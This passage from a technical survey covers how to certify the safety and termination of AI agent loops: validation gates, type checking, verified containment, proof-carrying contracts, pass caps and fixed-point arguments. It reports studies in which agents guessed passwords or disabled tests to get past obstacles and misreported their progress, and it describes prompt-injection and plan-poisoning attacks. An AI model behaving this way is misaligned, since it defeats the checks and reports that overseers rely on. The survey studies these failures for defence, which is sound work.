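The remedy is to hold such effects back until they pass the gate. *Cordon* (2026) stages them, keeping the agent's local changes reversible and releasing messages or payments only after the whole transaction passes validation. Once an effect has left the system, the system can at most record it and try to compensate. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services treat an agent's writes as tentative until the agent confirms them, because today an agent that triggers a payment by mistake usually cannot revoke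 it.

*Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Even fewer had one that could reverse external effects. When an effect can't be reversed, the certificate's author has to show that the gate acts before the effect happens.

### The repair loop with an exact gate

In the repair loop, whether the first condition can be checked depends on what "contains every validation check" means. If it means that the application still rejects all malformed input, a classical result in computability theory shows that no checker can decide it for every possible program. It is easier to check a property of the program's text. For example, engineers could put all the validation code into one module and have the gate reject any edit that changes that module's text.

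This leaves a gap, because an edit could add a new route to the database that never calls the module. One solution is to run the module as a separate service and give only that service the database password. The induction then goes as follows:

1. Before the first pass, a person confirms that the module contains the required checks and that nothing else can open the database.
2. On every pass, the gate accepts an edit only if the module, its settings, the libraries it uses and the database permissions are identical to the originals.
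3. If these are unchanged and the service is the only route, all input meets the original checks before it reaches the database.

With the invented numbers from earlier, the gate would now stop every unsafe edit. These make up 5% of edits, or an average of one in a full run of 20 passes. The per-pass failure rate for this property would fall from 0.5% to zero.

The other two conditions are easy to violate by accident. Running the tests executes code that the model wrote, and that code could overwrite the gate's reference copy or contact an outside server. The tests should therefore run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network access, no production data and no permission to write to the gate.

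Preserving the invariant is also no sign of progress. A gate that rejected every edit would preserve it perfectly and never fix a test.

### Type-checked agent programs

An existing compiler can check some properties exactly. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use one in *LACUNA*, a system in which an agent acts by writing short Scala programs. The surrounding program specifies the *type* of result required, such as a whole number or a list of names. The compiler checks the model's entire program against that type before any of it runs. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and can try again.

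In one example, an account balance is 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance. The model's program subtracts 50 but then returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the whole program before it runs, so the balance is still 100. In a language that finds such errors only while running, the subtraction would already have happened, and a retry might subtract another 50.

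An optional extension tracks authority, so a program can use a file or network connection only if the surrounding code has made it available at that point. A model with a read-only file handle and no network connection can read the file but can't send it anywhere, even if a planted instruction tells it to.

These guarantees depend on the soundness of the Scala compiler and on a "safe mode" that blocks two language features that a program could use to get around the types. The all-or-nothing behaviour applies only to programs that the compiler rejects. A program that compiles can still crash halfway, for instance when a server stops responding, and its earlier effects will remain.

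The larger limitation, Zhao and colleagues write, is that "well-typed is not correct." A program can have the right type and still use the wrong formula or call the wrong tool. On a benchmark of hard search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs that the best of three models wrote. Every program that ran was well typed, but the agent answered only 27.1% of the questions correctly. The checks also made some tasks harder. On customer-service tasks, the same model solved 76.0% in LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls.

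They also planted hostile instructions in the material that agents read. Of 949 attacks, 7 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 with o4-mini. Type checking can't stop an attack that misuses authority the task needs.

Engineers could apply this technique to the repair loop by defining a type called ValidatedInput that only the validation module can create, and making every database function require it. An edit that sent raw input to the database would then fail to compile. They would still have to protect the module and block ways around the type system.

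### Machine-checked containment

Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the software that carries out the model's requests, rather than checking what the model writes. In *Containment Verification*, they use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets its stated conditions. They represent the model as a procedure with no code inside it that may return any action of the permitted type, so any proof about the surrounding software must hold for every sequence of such actions.

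They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface that allows four kinds of action. Dafny verified three invariants:

- The agent reads files only inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only the tools on an approved list.
- It never exceeds its limit on steps.

The proof covers a formal model of PocketFlow's main loop. It applies to a running agent only if the verified interface is the agent's only way to affect the outside world. This is the second condition for a gate, called effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, or the content of what the agent writes, which may be false or manipulative. The strength of the result also depends on which tools are approved, since an agent that is allowed to use a general command line can do almost anything.

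A formal specification can also be empty without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and used three automatic tests to catch meaningless ones. In one experiment, the template had no field for an operation that one agent performed. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field blank. The condition "every recorded operation is allowed" was then true because there were no recorded operations. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three tests. Someone judging a certificate should therefore ask to see the specification reject a forbidden action, and ask for evidence that each condition applies to something that happens in real runs.

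### Proof-carrying contracts

A fixed list of permitted actions is often too crude, because whether a €900 booking is acceptable, for example, depends on what the agent has already spent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent must attach to every tool call a formal proof that the call is acceptable. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted model does that work, and checking the proof is comparatively easy.

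Their main example is an agent that arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because no valid proof exists. It also blocks the agent from sending the passport to another address when a planted email tells it to. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the attack.

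The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The proof has to cover every state consistent with what the agent can see, every effect that a formal model of the tool allows, and every moment during the call. A gate that compares only the states before and after a pass would miss a budget that the agent exceeds and then restores.

The paper's main theorem is that, under four assumptions, the constraints hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does. The proof is by induction over operations.

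- The proof checker is sound.
- The models of the tools include everything the tools can really do.
- A start-up step activates the contract only in a state that satisfies it, and the Airlock's own actions between calls preserve it.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

The third assumption provides the start of the chain. The second is probably the hardest to defend when someone else runs the service. If the model of the booking tool omits a currency fee, the agent can give a valid proof and still spend more than €2,000.

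The theorem also can't correct a badly written contract. The hotel ratings in the example come from a language model with a fixed prompt, and both parties agree in advance to treat those ratings as true. The contract guarantees a recorded rating of at least 7, but the family may still dislike the hotel.

### From the formal model to the running system

All these proofs are about a mathematical description of the software, so someone has to argue separately that the running system matches it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check that the conclusions follow from the definitions, and separately lists the assumptions that connect the definitions to the deployed system.

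Two recent systems for long-running agents differ in how closely their proofs apply to the deployed software. *PerMIT* (2026) has a Lean proof about the integrity of actions by an agent with stored memory. The proof starts from any memory that satisfies the invariant, so it also applies to an agent already in use if its current memory can be shown to satisfy it. It doesn't show that the deployed software matches the Lean version. *Agenra* (2026) has proofs about functions that the deployed authorisation system uses, but they still rely on assumptions about the tools' descriptions, the content scanners' judgments and any hidden effects of the tools.

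The repair loop's comparison of the module with its original is simple enough to verify completely. The certificate's author would have to support the rest with other evidence, such as an audit of the database permissions, attempts to escape the sandbox, and a review by someone who knows what the original validation checks were supposed to catch.

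## Making the loop stop

A loop can preserve its invariant on every pass and still run all night, spending money and repeating whatever it does to the outside world. A certificate can make three different claims about stopping:

- *The loop always halts.* Every possible run ends, whatever the model outputs.
- *The loop halts with probability one.* Endless runs are conceivable, but their total probability is zero. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, you could in principle get tails forever, but the chance of n tails in a row shrinks towards zero as n grows.
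- *The loop halts having finished the task.* The run ends, and its final state meets the goal.

An agent that gives up immediately always halts but finishes nothing. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, describes a run in which GPT-5.4 reported the correct fare and arrival time for a ride, then stopped at the last button without booking it. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, Anthropic's Haiku model never ran out of time, yet 74.9% of its attempts ended no better than the baseline.

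### Why loops need a cap

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose H were such a program. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to predict whether p halts when given its own text. If H predicts that p halts, D runs forever; otherwise D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H can't exist.

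An agent that can write and run code can carry out any computation, given enough memory and passes. So no general method can decide whether such agent loops halt, because it would also solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, which is undecidable. We can still prove that a particular loop halts, and a cap on passes makes this easy. The cap replaces a liveness property (the loop eventually stops) with a safety property (the loop never exceeds the cap), which a counter can enforce.

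The counter works only if each pass ends. In the repair loop, the model's edit could add an infinite loop to the application, and the tests would never finish. The software that runs the agent should kill any pass that exceeds a time limit, along with every process the pass started. The count should also survive restarts, or a scheduler that restarts the agent after each cut-off will give it another 20 passes.

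The cap must also cover every way the loop can repeat. Hou and colleagues note that a limit on a nested agent's turns doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps calling that agent. One of the unbounded loops they confirmed was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model returned an empty answer, the code added a request for "a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on retries.

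An exit that depends on the model's output does not cap the loop, because the model may never trigger it. In 26 of the 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, the model controlled termination. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that tried to give up but was still writing "I am giving up" on turn 71. Such exits can still save time without being part of the proof that the loop halts. The loop in Shrivastava's *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) may stop when a critic approves the draft or when drafts stop changing, but the proof that it always halts uses only the unconditional cap.

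### A bound on passes and cost

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, states the argument for a cap formally, using a small programming language for describing agents. Its loop construct, fix, follows two rules:

fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v

Here e is the body of the loop, v is the current input and n is the number of passes left. When n is 0, the loop returns v unchanged. Otherwise the body runs once, and it can repeat only by calling a copy of the loop with one fewer pass left.

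Liu proves by induction that fixₙ ends within n passes, provided that every call to a model or tool returns. With n = 0, nothing runs. If a loop with n − 1 passes left always ends within n − 1 passes, then a loop with n left runs its body once and ends within 1 + (n − 1) = n passes. Liu checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq, treating model and tool calls as functions that always return an answer. Real services sometimes hang, so engineers need timeouts to justify that assumption.

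A cost bound follows: the total is at most n times the cost of the most expensive call. For 20 steps at one cent per call, Liu gives a maximum of $0.20. But this counts one call per pass, and most agents call a model and then a tool. When Liu compares the bound with real runs, the formula allows two calls per pass, which raises the maximum to 40 calls, or $0.40. One research agent with this limit made only 15. A safer formula is

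maximum cost = passes × calls per pass × maximum cost per call,

where the last number is the price of a call with the longest context the loop allows, because a growing conversation makes later calls more expensive.

The theorem also assumes that the body calls the loop at most once per pass, which the language's types don't enforce. An agent might split its task in two and hand each half to a new copy of itself. If every copy does the same, a limit of 20 restricts only how deeply the copies are nested, so there could be 2²⁰ − 1 passes, more than a million. A single counter shared by all the copies limits the total number of passes.

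### Ranking functions

A cap on the number of passes ends a run regardless of its progress, while a *ranking function* can give a bound based on progress. It assigns each state a non-negative whole number V, which must fall by at least one on every pass until the loop halts. A loop that starts with V = 15 can run for at most 15 passes. V is restricted to whole numbers because fractions can keep falling forever, as in the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A cap of 20 passes is also a ranking function, with V equal to the number of passes left.

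Suppose the repair loop starts with five failing tests. The number of failing tests, f, is not a ranking function, because it stays the same when the gate rejects an edit. To fix this, we can have the gate reject every edit that doesn't reduce f, and stop the loop after three rejections in a row. Let r be the number of tries left, which returns to 3 after each accepted edit. Then

V = 3(f − 1) + r

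starts at 15. A rejected edit lowers r by one. An accepted edit takes at least 3 off the first term and adds at most 2 to r, so V falls by at least one either way. The loop halts within 15 passes, though possibly with tests still failing. The proof breaks down if the model can add failing tests, or if a test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code.

The probabilistic version is a *ranking supermartingale*. V may rise on some passes, but from every unfinished state the loop can reach, the expected value of V after the next pass must be at least a fixed amount ε below its current value. Since V can't go below zero, the expected number of passes is at most the starting value of V divided by ε, and the loop halts with probability one. For the repair loop, suppose V is 4 while the task is unfinished and 0 once it is finished. With a 25% chance of finishing on each pass, the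 expected value of V after one pass is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The expected drop is 1, so the expected number of passes is at most 4.

The fixed amount is needed to keep the expected number of passes finite. If V starts at 1 and goes up or down by 1 with equal probability on each pass, it reaches zero with probability one, but the expected number of passes is infinite.

### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, analyse a loop in which a language model works with a formal verifier. The loop has four stages, completed in order: generating code, compiling it, finding its loop invariants, and proving it correct with an automated solver. Each pass clears the current stage with probability δ. Otherwise the loop repeats that stage.

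Let E be the expected number of passes needed to clear one stage. The first pass always happens, and with probability 1 − δ it leaves the loop where it began. So

E = 1 + (1 − δ)E, which gives E = 1/δ.

Four stages take 4/δ passes on average, or 8 if δ is 0.5. As long as δ is above zero, the loop finishes with probability one. If V is the number of stages left, it falls by δ per pass on average, so the ranking argument gives the same bound.

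A deadline requires more than an average. The loop is unfinished after k passes if fewer than four of them succeeded, which has probability

P(unfinished after k) = Σ C(k, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i passes out of k. Dantas and colleagues print a simpler bound, a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, but with the constant they define it is wrong. For δ = 0.1, it says that at most about 0.15% of runs need more than 97 passes. The exact formula gives about 1%, and in their own simulations the slowest 1% of runs took about 97 passes or more. Anyone setting a timeout should use the exact formula.

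Dantas and colleagues report that the theorem matched more than 90,000 trials. In each trial, a computer drew four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up. For δ = 0.1, the average was 39.876 passes, against a predicted 40. This confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about language models, since the trials didn't use any. They leave tests with real models to future work.

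The theorem assumes that no stage has to be redone. In practice, a failed proof may reveal a mistake in the code, which then has to compile again. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the loop would need four successes in a row, and with δ = 0.5 the expected number of passes would be 30 instead of 8.

It also assumes that δ is the same on every retry, whatever has gone wrong before. Dantas and colleagues support their choice of values with success rates from earlier studies, such as 54.3% for GPT-4 repairing vulnerabilities in a single attempt. A model with a 54.3% chance on every task would have that first-attempt rate, but so would one that always succeeds on 54.3% of tasks and never on the rest, in which case retrying is useless.

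### Evidence on agents that stall

Measurements suggest that retries are often far from independent. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for exact repeats, in which an agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history and in 57.3% when software summarised the older parts. To test the effect of memory, they removed the record of the latest call from each of 300 histories. The model then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

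Runs with repeats failed more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of runs with repeats failed, compared with 12% of runs without them. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, so stopping the repetition may not help. When Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid repeats, the share of runs containing them fell to 6.1%, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rose more for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

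Other studies found similar behaviour. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), a small Llama model failed one programming problem with the same type of error on all five attempts, and some problems were too hard for every model tested. In *BrowserForge* (2026), 29 of a small web agent's 100 runs got stuck clicking the same spot on an unchanging page, and only 11 ended cleanly. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than their successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark.

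Repetition is a reason to check on a run, but it doesn't prove that the run will fail. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repetition in successful runs too, and *iOSWorld* notes that a simple repetition detector also flags harmless scrolling.

The clearest evidence on agents that don't stop comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took software repair tasks that agents could normally attempt and added obstacles, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to edit. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had up to 80 steps per task. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents had seen enough to know this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit.

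Some agents also tried to get around the obstacle, for instance by guessing passwords or disabling tests. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Adding a tool for requesting human help, with instructions for its use, cut the share of runs that reached the cap to 6.7%. The share with an unsafe request after the agent had enough evidence to stop fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. With the tool, however, agents in ten runs gave up over a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had kept trying.

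### How often the repair loop reaches its cap

If the repair loop had a constant 25% chance of finishing on each pass, it would take 1/0.25 = 4 passes on average without a cap. The probability that it is still unfinished after 20 passes is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Now suppose that 10% of tasks are nearly impossible, with a 0.1% chance of success per pass, and the rest have a 27.8% chance. The average success rate on the first pass is still 25%, so a test of single passes would show no difference. But 9.9% of runs now reach the cap, about thirty times as many as before, and the expected number of passes without a cap rises from 4 to about 103. The ranking argument required an expected drop of 1 from every unfinished state, but on the hard tasks the drop is 0.004.

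Raising the cap to 40 passes would hardly help, because 9.6% of runs would still be unfinished. After ten failed passes, hard tasks already make up 74% of the remaining runs, and the chance that the next pass succeeds has fallen to about 7%. By pass 40, nearly all the remaining runs are hard tasks.

The chance of finishing on each pass may also fall as the loop works on a task, for example because earlier failed attempts clutter the context. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) models the effectiveness of successive debugging attempts as exponential decay. If the chance starts at 25% and halves after every failed pass, about 58% of uncapped runs never finish, so the loop needs a cap to halt with probability one.

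| Chance of finishing on each pass | Average on the first pass | Unfinished after 20 passes | Expected passes without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for every task | 25% | 0.3% | 4 |
| 0.1% for a tenth of tasks, 27.8% for the rest | 25% | 9.9% | 103 |
| 25%, halved after each failure | 25% | 58% | Infinite |

A falling success rate doesn't show whether old attempts are getting in the way or the model can't do the task. Clearing the context may help in the first case, and Dantas and colleagues suggest doing so when the recent success rate drops below 30%, but it won't help in the second. To support a claim about finishing, whoever writes the certificate should run the whole loop on representative tasks and count how many runs reach the cap. A higher cap can increase the risk of violations because longer runs give them more opportunities to occur.

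### The state at cut-off

If the software checks the counter only between passes, the invariant also holds at cut-off because every pass preserved it. The repair loop's latest accepted code therefore still contains all the original validation checks.

A timeout during a pass can leave half-written files, a partly updated database or a process still running. The software should then stop every process the pass started, discard the unaccepted work and restore the last accepted state. It should also cancel any messages and payments that the gate has not yet released. This cleanup takes time and may cost money, so the loop's limits should leave a reserve for it.

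Halting an agent is sometimes unsafe. If the agent has switched off a server's alarms for maintenance, halting it leaves the server unmonitored. The certificate then needs a fallback, such as a short script that switches the alarms back on. It also needs a stronger invariant, which is that the fallback reaches a safe state within the reserved time from every state in which a cut-off can happen. Ordinary software should run the fallback, because a model that has just used up its passes may not be reliable enough to do it.

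Whoever receives the result must also be able to tell whether the loop finished. In Liu's language, a loop that reaches its limit returns its current value, which has the same type as a finished answer. A separate status field would prevent the next program from treating a partial repair as a complete one.

An earlier state can be better than the last one. Shrivastava had a small model revise answers to 60 questions over six passes and found that picking the highest-scoring draft instead of the last raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true gain is probably smaller, because Shrivastava used the same noisy score to pick the drafts and measure the improvement. In the repair loop, the software could keep whichever accepted version passes the most tests, since every accepted version satisfies the invariant.

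Anyone who takes over from the agent needs to know what it has changed and tested. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a language model grade agents' requests for help. Nearly all the requests described the obstacle fully, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. The repair loop's software can supply that information from its records. When the loop is cut off, the software should mark the run as unfinished, list the accepted edits and the tests that still fail, and leave the original application in service until someone has reviewed the new code.

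## Checking whether repeated refinement settles, and on what

A cap ends the repair loop after 20 passes, whatever state the code is in. Many developers expect a refinement loop to finish sooner because the model runs out of things to change. A certificate might rely on that expectation to justify stopping when the output stops changing, or to predict the state a run will end in. Papers on agent loops often support such claims with one of two fixed-point theorems.

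### Two fixed-point theorems

Stefan Banach's theorem is about a map F on a *complete metric space*. A metric space is a set with a distance d between any two members. It is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. The real numbers are complete, but the fractions are not, because a sequence of fractions can close in on √2, which is not a fraction. F must also be a contraction: for some constant k below 1 and every pair x and y,

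d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y).

F then has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. After t passes, the distance to the fixed point is at most kᵗ times the original distance.

For example, F(x) = x/2 + 3 is a contraction on the real numbers with k = ½. Applying F repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on. Starting from 20 gives 13, 9.5, 7.75, 6.875 and so on. Both sequences approach 6, which is the fixed point because 6/2 + 3 = 6.

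The same k has to work for every pair. On the numbers from 1 upwards, F(x) = x + 1/x also brings any two points closer together, but the factor approaches 1 as the numbers grow. Starting from 1, repeated application gives 2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.24 and so on. The steps keep shrinking, but the sequence grows without limit instead of settling, since 1/x is never zero.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem uses an order instead of a distance. It requires a *complete lattice*, an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. F must preserve the order, so that if x ≤ y, then F(x) ≤ F(y). F then has a smallest and a largest fixed point. If the lattice is finite, applying F repeatedly reaches the smallest fixed point from the bottom element and the largest from the top.

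The whole numbers from 0 to 10 form a complete lattice. If the earlier map rounds x/2 down, 5 becomes 2 + 3 = 5. From 0, the sequence is 3, 4, 5, 5. From 10, it is 8, 7, 6, 6. The fixed points are 5 and 6, and the starting value determines which one the loop reaches. A loop that does not preserve order may never settle. For example, F(x) = 10 − x reverses the order, and from 0 it alternates between 10 and 0 forever.

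### Whether language models meet the conditions

Contraction is much harder to satisfy than completeness. Completeness is rarely a problem because texts up to a given length form a finite set, and every finite metric space is complete.

The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Under this distance, a contraction must send two texts that are one edit apart to outputs less than one edit apart. Edit distance is a whole number, so those outputs must be identical. A chain of single edits connects any two texts, so a contraction must give the same output for every input, which no useful revision prompt does.

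Researchers often compare *embeddings* instead, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings usually lie close together. But two texts with nearly identical embeddings can lead to very different revisions. Tacheny treats embeddings as a way to observe a loop and does not claim they are its true state.

It is also hard to find an order that a model preserves. Even if draft A is better than draft B, the model's revision of A can be worse than its revision of B. The ordinary software around the model is more promising. For example, a static analyser that traces which functions untrusted input can reach preserves an order, because marking more functions at the start can never lead to fewer being marked at the end.

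Both theorems also assume that the same input always gives the same output. Random sampling breaks this assumption, so anyone claiming convergence has to specify whether the claim is about every run, the average run or something weaker.

### What happens when models revise repeatedly

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, for ten passes each. The prompt included each ICML paper's title and asked for clearer, more concise writing that preserved every claim and number. They counted an abstract as settled when two passes in a row each changed less than 2% of the text, measured by edit distance, and changed the word count by less than 3%.

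All 50 abstracts settled in this sense. They took an average of 2.42 passes with the model's default randomness and 1.38 at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. At temperature 0, the average edit shrank from 5.9% of the text on the first pass to 0.03% on the tenth.

Yet the same data show that the update was not a fixed map. At temperature 0, every abstract was unchanged on at least one pass, but only 92% were unchanged on the last pass. The other four had been unchanged on an earlier pass and then changed again. One unchanged pass therefore doesn't prove that a text is a fixed point, even at temperature 0.

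With default randomness, the average edit fell along an exponential curve towards about 0.7% of the text per pass, not towards zero. If edits of that size all went in the same direction, 50 of them could change up to 35% of a text. They may well cancel out, but ten passes are too few to show whether they do.

The experiment also doesn't measure k. A contraction would bring two different abstracts with the same title to the same final text, but Wu, Xu and colleagues started from only one abstract per title. To check quality, they asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare versions of ten abstracts. It preferred the final version every time and gave every version full marks for technical accuracy. Those scores suggest there were no gross errors, but they don't show that Gemini would have noticed a lost qualification.

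The prompt makes a large difference to whether repeated refinement settles. Tacheny ran two loops of 50 passes on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. One prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with the same meaning. Successive versions had similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means identical, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The other prompt asked the model to summarise the text and negate its main idea. Successive versions mostly had similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable group of versions formed.

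Tacheny calls the first loop "contractive", by which he means only that its text eventually stays within one cluster of similar texts. The number of clusters depended on how tight a cluster had to be, so the same run could be counted as having five, two or one. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it shows that both behaviours are possible but not how common they are.

Shrivastava originally claimed that a loop of one model writing and another criticising was a Banach contraction. He withdrew the claim because nobody had proved that the loop shrinks distances by a factor k below 1, and because the model's answers varied between calls. He kept the proof that the loop terminates and a measurement of the distance between the embeddings of successive drafts. Over six drafts for each of the 60 questions, that distance fell on average, but it fell steadily in only about 5% of runs.

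*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) studies a loop in which one agent describes the patterns in a data set, a second makes predictions from the description, and a third uses the errors to revise the instructions for the next description. Li explicitly assumes that the average update, measured in embeddings, is a contraction, so Banach's theorem applies to the averaged update. Actual outputs only stay within roughly σ/(1 − k) of the fixed point, where k is the contraction factor and σ is the typical size of the random variation in one pass. If k is 0.8 and σ is 0.1, that distance is about 0.5. Li checks the assumption by showing that successive steps get smaller, but this doesn't establish a contraction, because repeatedly replacing a positive number x with x + 1/x also produces shrinking steps while x grows without limit.

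### Stopping when the output stops changing

For a true contraction, a small step does show that the fixed point is near. If the last pass moved the state by a distance s, the remaining distance is at most

s · k/(1 − k).

If the contraction factor k is 0.5, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most the size of the last step. If k is 0.95, it can be 19 times the last step. A threshold on change therefore can't guarantee that the output is close to the fixed point unless k is known, and for language models it usually isn't.

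Such a rule may still save money. Shrivastava's simplest version stops once two successive embedding distances fall below 0.06. On the 60 questions, it stopped after an average of 3.92 drafts instead of six and used 38% fewer tokens, while the average quality score fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. But always stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer tokens, and the first draft scored 0.030 higher than the sixth, though that difference could be due to chance. On this task, later drafts added little quality for the stopping rule to preserve.

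In the repair loop, a stopping rule based on whether the code changed would not distinguish a rejected edit from a finished task. The gate rejects 4.5% of edits (90% of the 5% that are unsafe), which leaves the code unchanged. If the loop stopped at the first unchanged pass, about 15% of runs would stop after a rejected edit with tests still failing, since 4.5/(4.5 + 25) ≈ 0.15. Requiring two unchanged passes in a row would reduce this to about 0.8% if rejections are independent. If the model keeps proposing the same forbidden edit, the second pass adds little information.

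*S-AI-Recursive* (Slaoui, 2026) tested a rule that stops a loop when its state stops changing. The experiment used 30 Sudoku puzzles that an ordinary algorithm can solve by repeatedly ruling out digits, and sometimes froze the state for a few passes before the puzzle was finished. Without freezes, the loop solved every puzzle under this rule. With a freeze probability of 10%, it solved 7%, because the rule usually stopped it during a freeze. With a rule based on how many possibilities remained open, it solved 97%. Slaoui designed the freezes to expose the first rule's weakness, so the figures don't estimate how often real loops stall.

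The repair loop already has a direct signal in its tests. If they fail and the code has stopped changing, the loop is stuck.

### Settling on a harmful state

Suppose the gate misses an edit that removes a validation check, and all the tests now pass. The loop ends, and further passes might leave the code unchanged. The run has settled by any measure of change, but the application is insecure. A contraction could make this worse because it has only one fixed point. If that point is an insecure program, every run converges to it, including runs that start with secure code.

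The amount of change is also a poor measure of whether the property that matters has changed. In a 10,000-character file, deleting a 60-character validation check changes 0.6% of the text, well below the 2% threshold in the abstract experiment. The pass that broke the application could therefore count as evidence that the loop had settled. Reformatting the whole file might change 30% of the text without changing the program's behaviour. Embeddings have a similar weakness, because no one trains them to put every secure program far from every insecure one.

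*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) presents evidence that loops can move towards harmful plans. In 217 runs, an attacker's program inserted a harmful step into an agent's plan, and the model reviewed and revised the plan over ten rounds. Wang measured how much each revision changed the plan using the *Jaccard distance*, the fraction of all items in the two versions that appear in only one of them. The median ratio of each distance to the previous one was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.85). Wang calls this an empirical contraction constant and reports that no run reached a clean plan.

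The experiment's design guaranteed that last result, because the attacker's program put the harmful step back after every revision. Even a model that deleted the step every time would never have reached a clean plan.

The ratio of 0.78 is not a contraction constant either. A contraction has to bring *any* two plans closer together, while Wang compared successive steps within a run. Each ratio is a lower bound on k, but no number of them can show that k is below 1 for all plans. Taking the median also hides the largest ratios, which matter most. If four passes each multiply a distance by 0.78 and the fifth triples it, the median ratio is 0.78, but the distance grows by 11% every five passes.

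Wang's classification of the runs supports the same conclusion. It lists the five combinations of model and attack with the highest success rates. None of their runs settled, and between 40% and 75% oscillated, meaning that the distances varied widely without moving steadily in one direction. Whenever a distance rises, the ratio is above 1. The measurement also doesn't match the argument, because it uses the overlap between written plans, while the argument is about distances between the model's internal states.

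Wang says that this is not a formal fixed-point theorem because the set of plans is not complete. Limiting the length of plans would fix that, but a proof that revision is a contraction would still be missing. The runs show a narrower result, that reviewing a plan doesn't protect an agent if an attacker can rewrite the plan after each review.

### Loops that provably converge

Convergence is easier to prove when the update is a known algorithm. Slaoui's maze solver gives every square a value that depends on its distance from the exit. On each pass, it recalculates each square's value from the best neighbouring value, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. If no value was wrong by more than e before the pass, none is wrong by more than 0.9e afterwards, because choosing the best neighbour cannot increase the largest error. So the update is a contraction with k = 0.9, where the distance between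 two sets of values is the largest difference on any square.

With a stopping rule based on both change and confidence, the solver still solved all 80 mazes, using an average of 11.31 passes instead of a fixed 20. About 8.2 of those passes came after it had first found a correct path, and it needed them to confirm that it had converged.

For Sudoku, Slaoui relies on the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The state is the list of digits still possible in each cell, and each pass crosses some out. Starting with fewer possibilities never leaves more at the end, so the update preserves order. The state must also stop changing, because 81 cells with at most nine possible digits each allow at most 729 passes that cross anything out. Slaoui measured a typical shrinkage factor of 0.95 but distinguishes it from a proved contraction. Here too, the fixed point may not be a solution, because some puzzles can't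 be finished by crossing out alone, and on these the algorithm settles on an incomplete grid. The experiment used only puzzles the algorithm could finish.

Neither proof involves a language model. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) proves a result that can cover language models. It sets conditions on how much the models' proposals help, and acceptance depends on an exact checker. Several agents each control one part of a shared solution. On every pass, they propose changes to their parts, and the checker calculates how each proposal would affect a total cost. A coordinator then accepts proposals that don't interfere with each other, or a combination that lowers the cost further, so the cost never rises.

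Let the *gap* be the current cost minus the lowest possible cost. The theorem states that after K passes

average gap ≤ (1 − α)ᴷ · starting gap + (B/α) · (1 − (1 − α)ᴷ).

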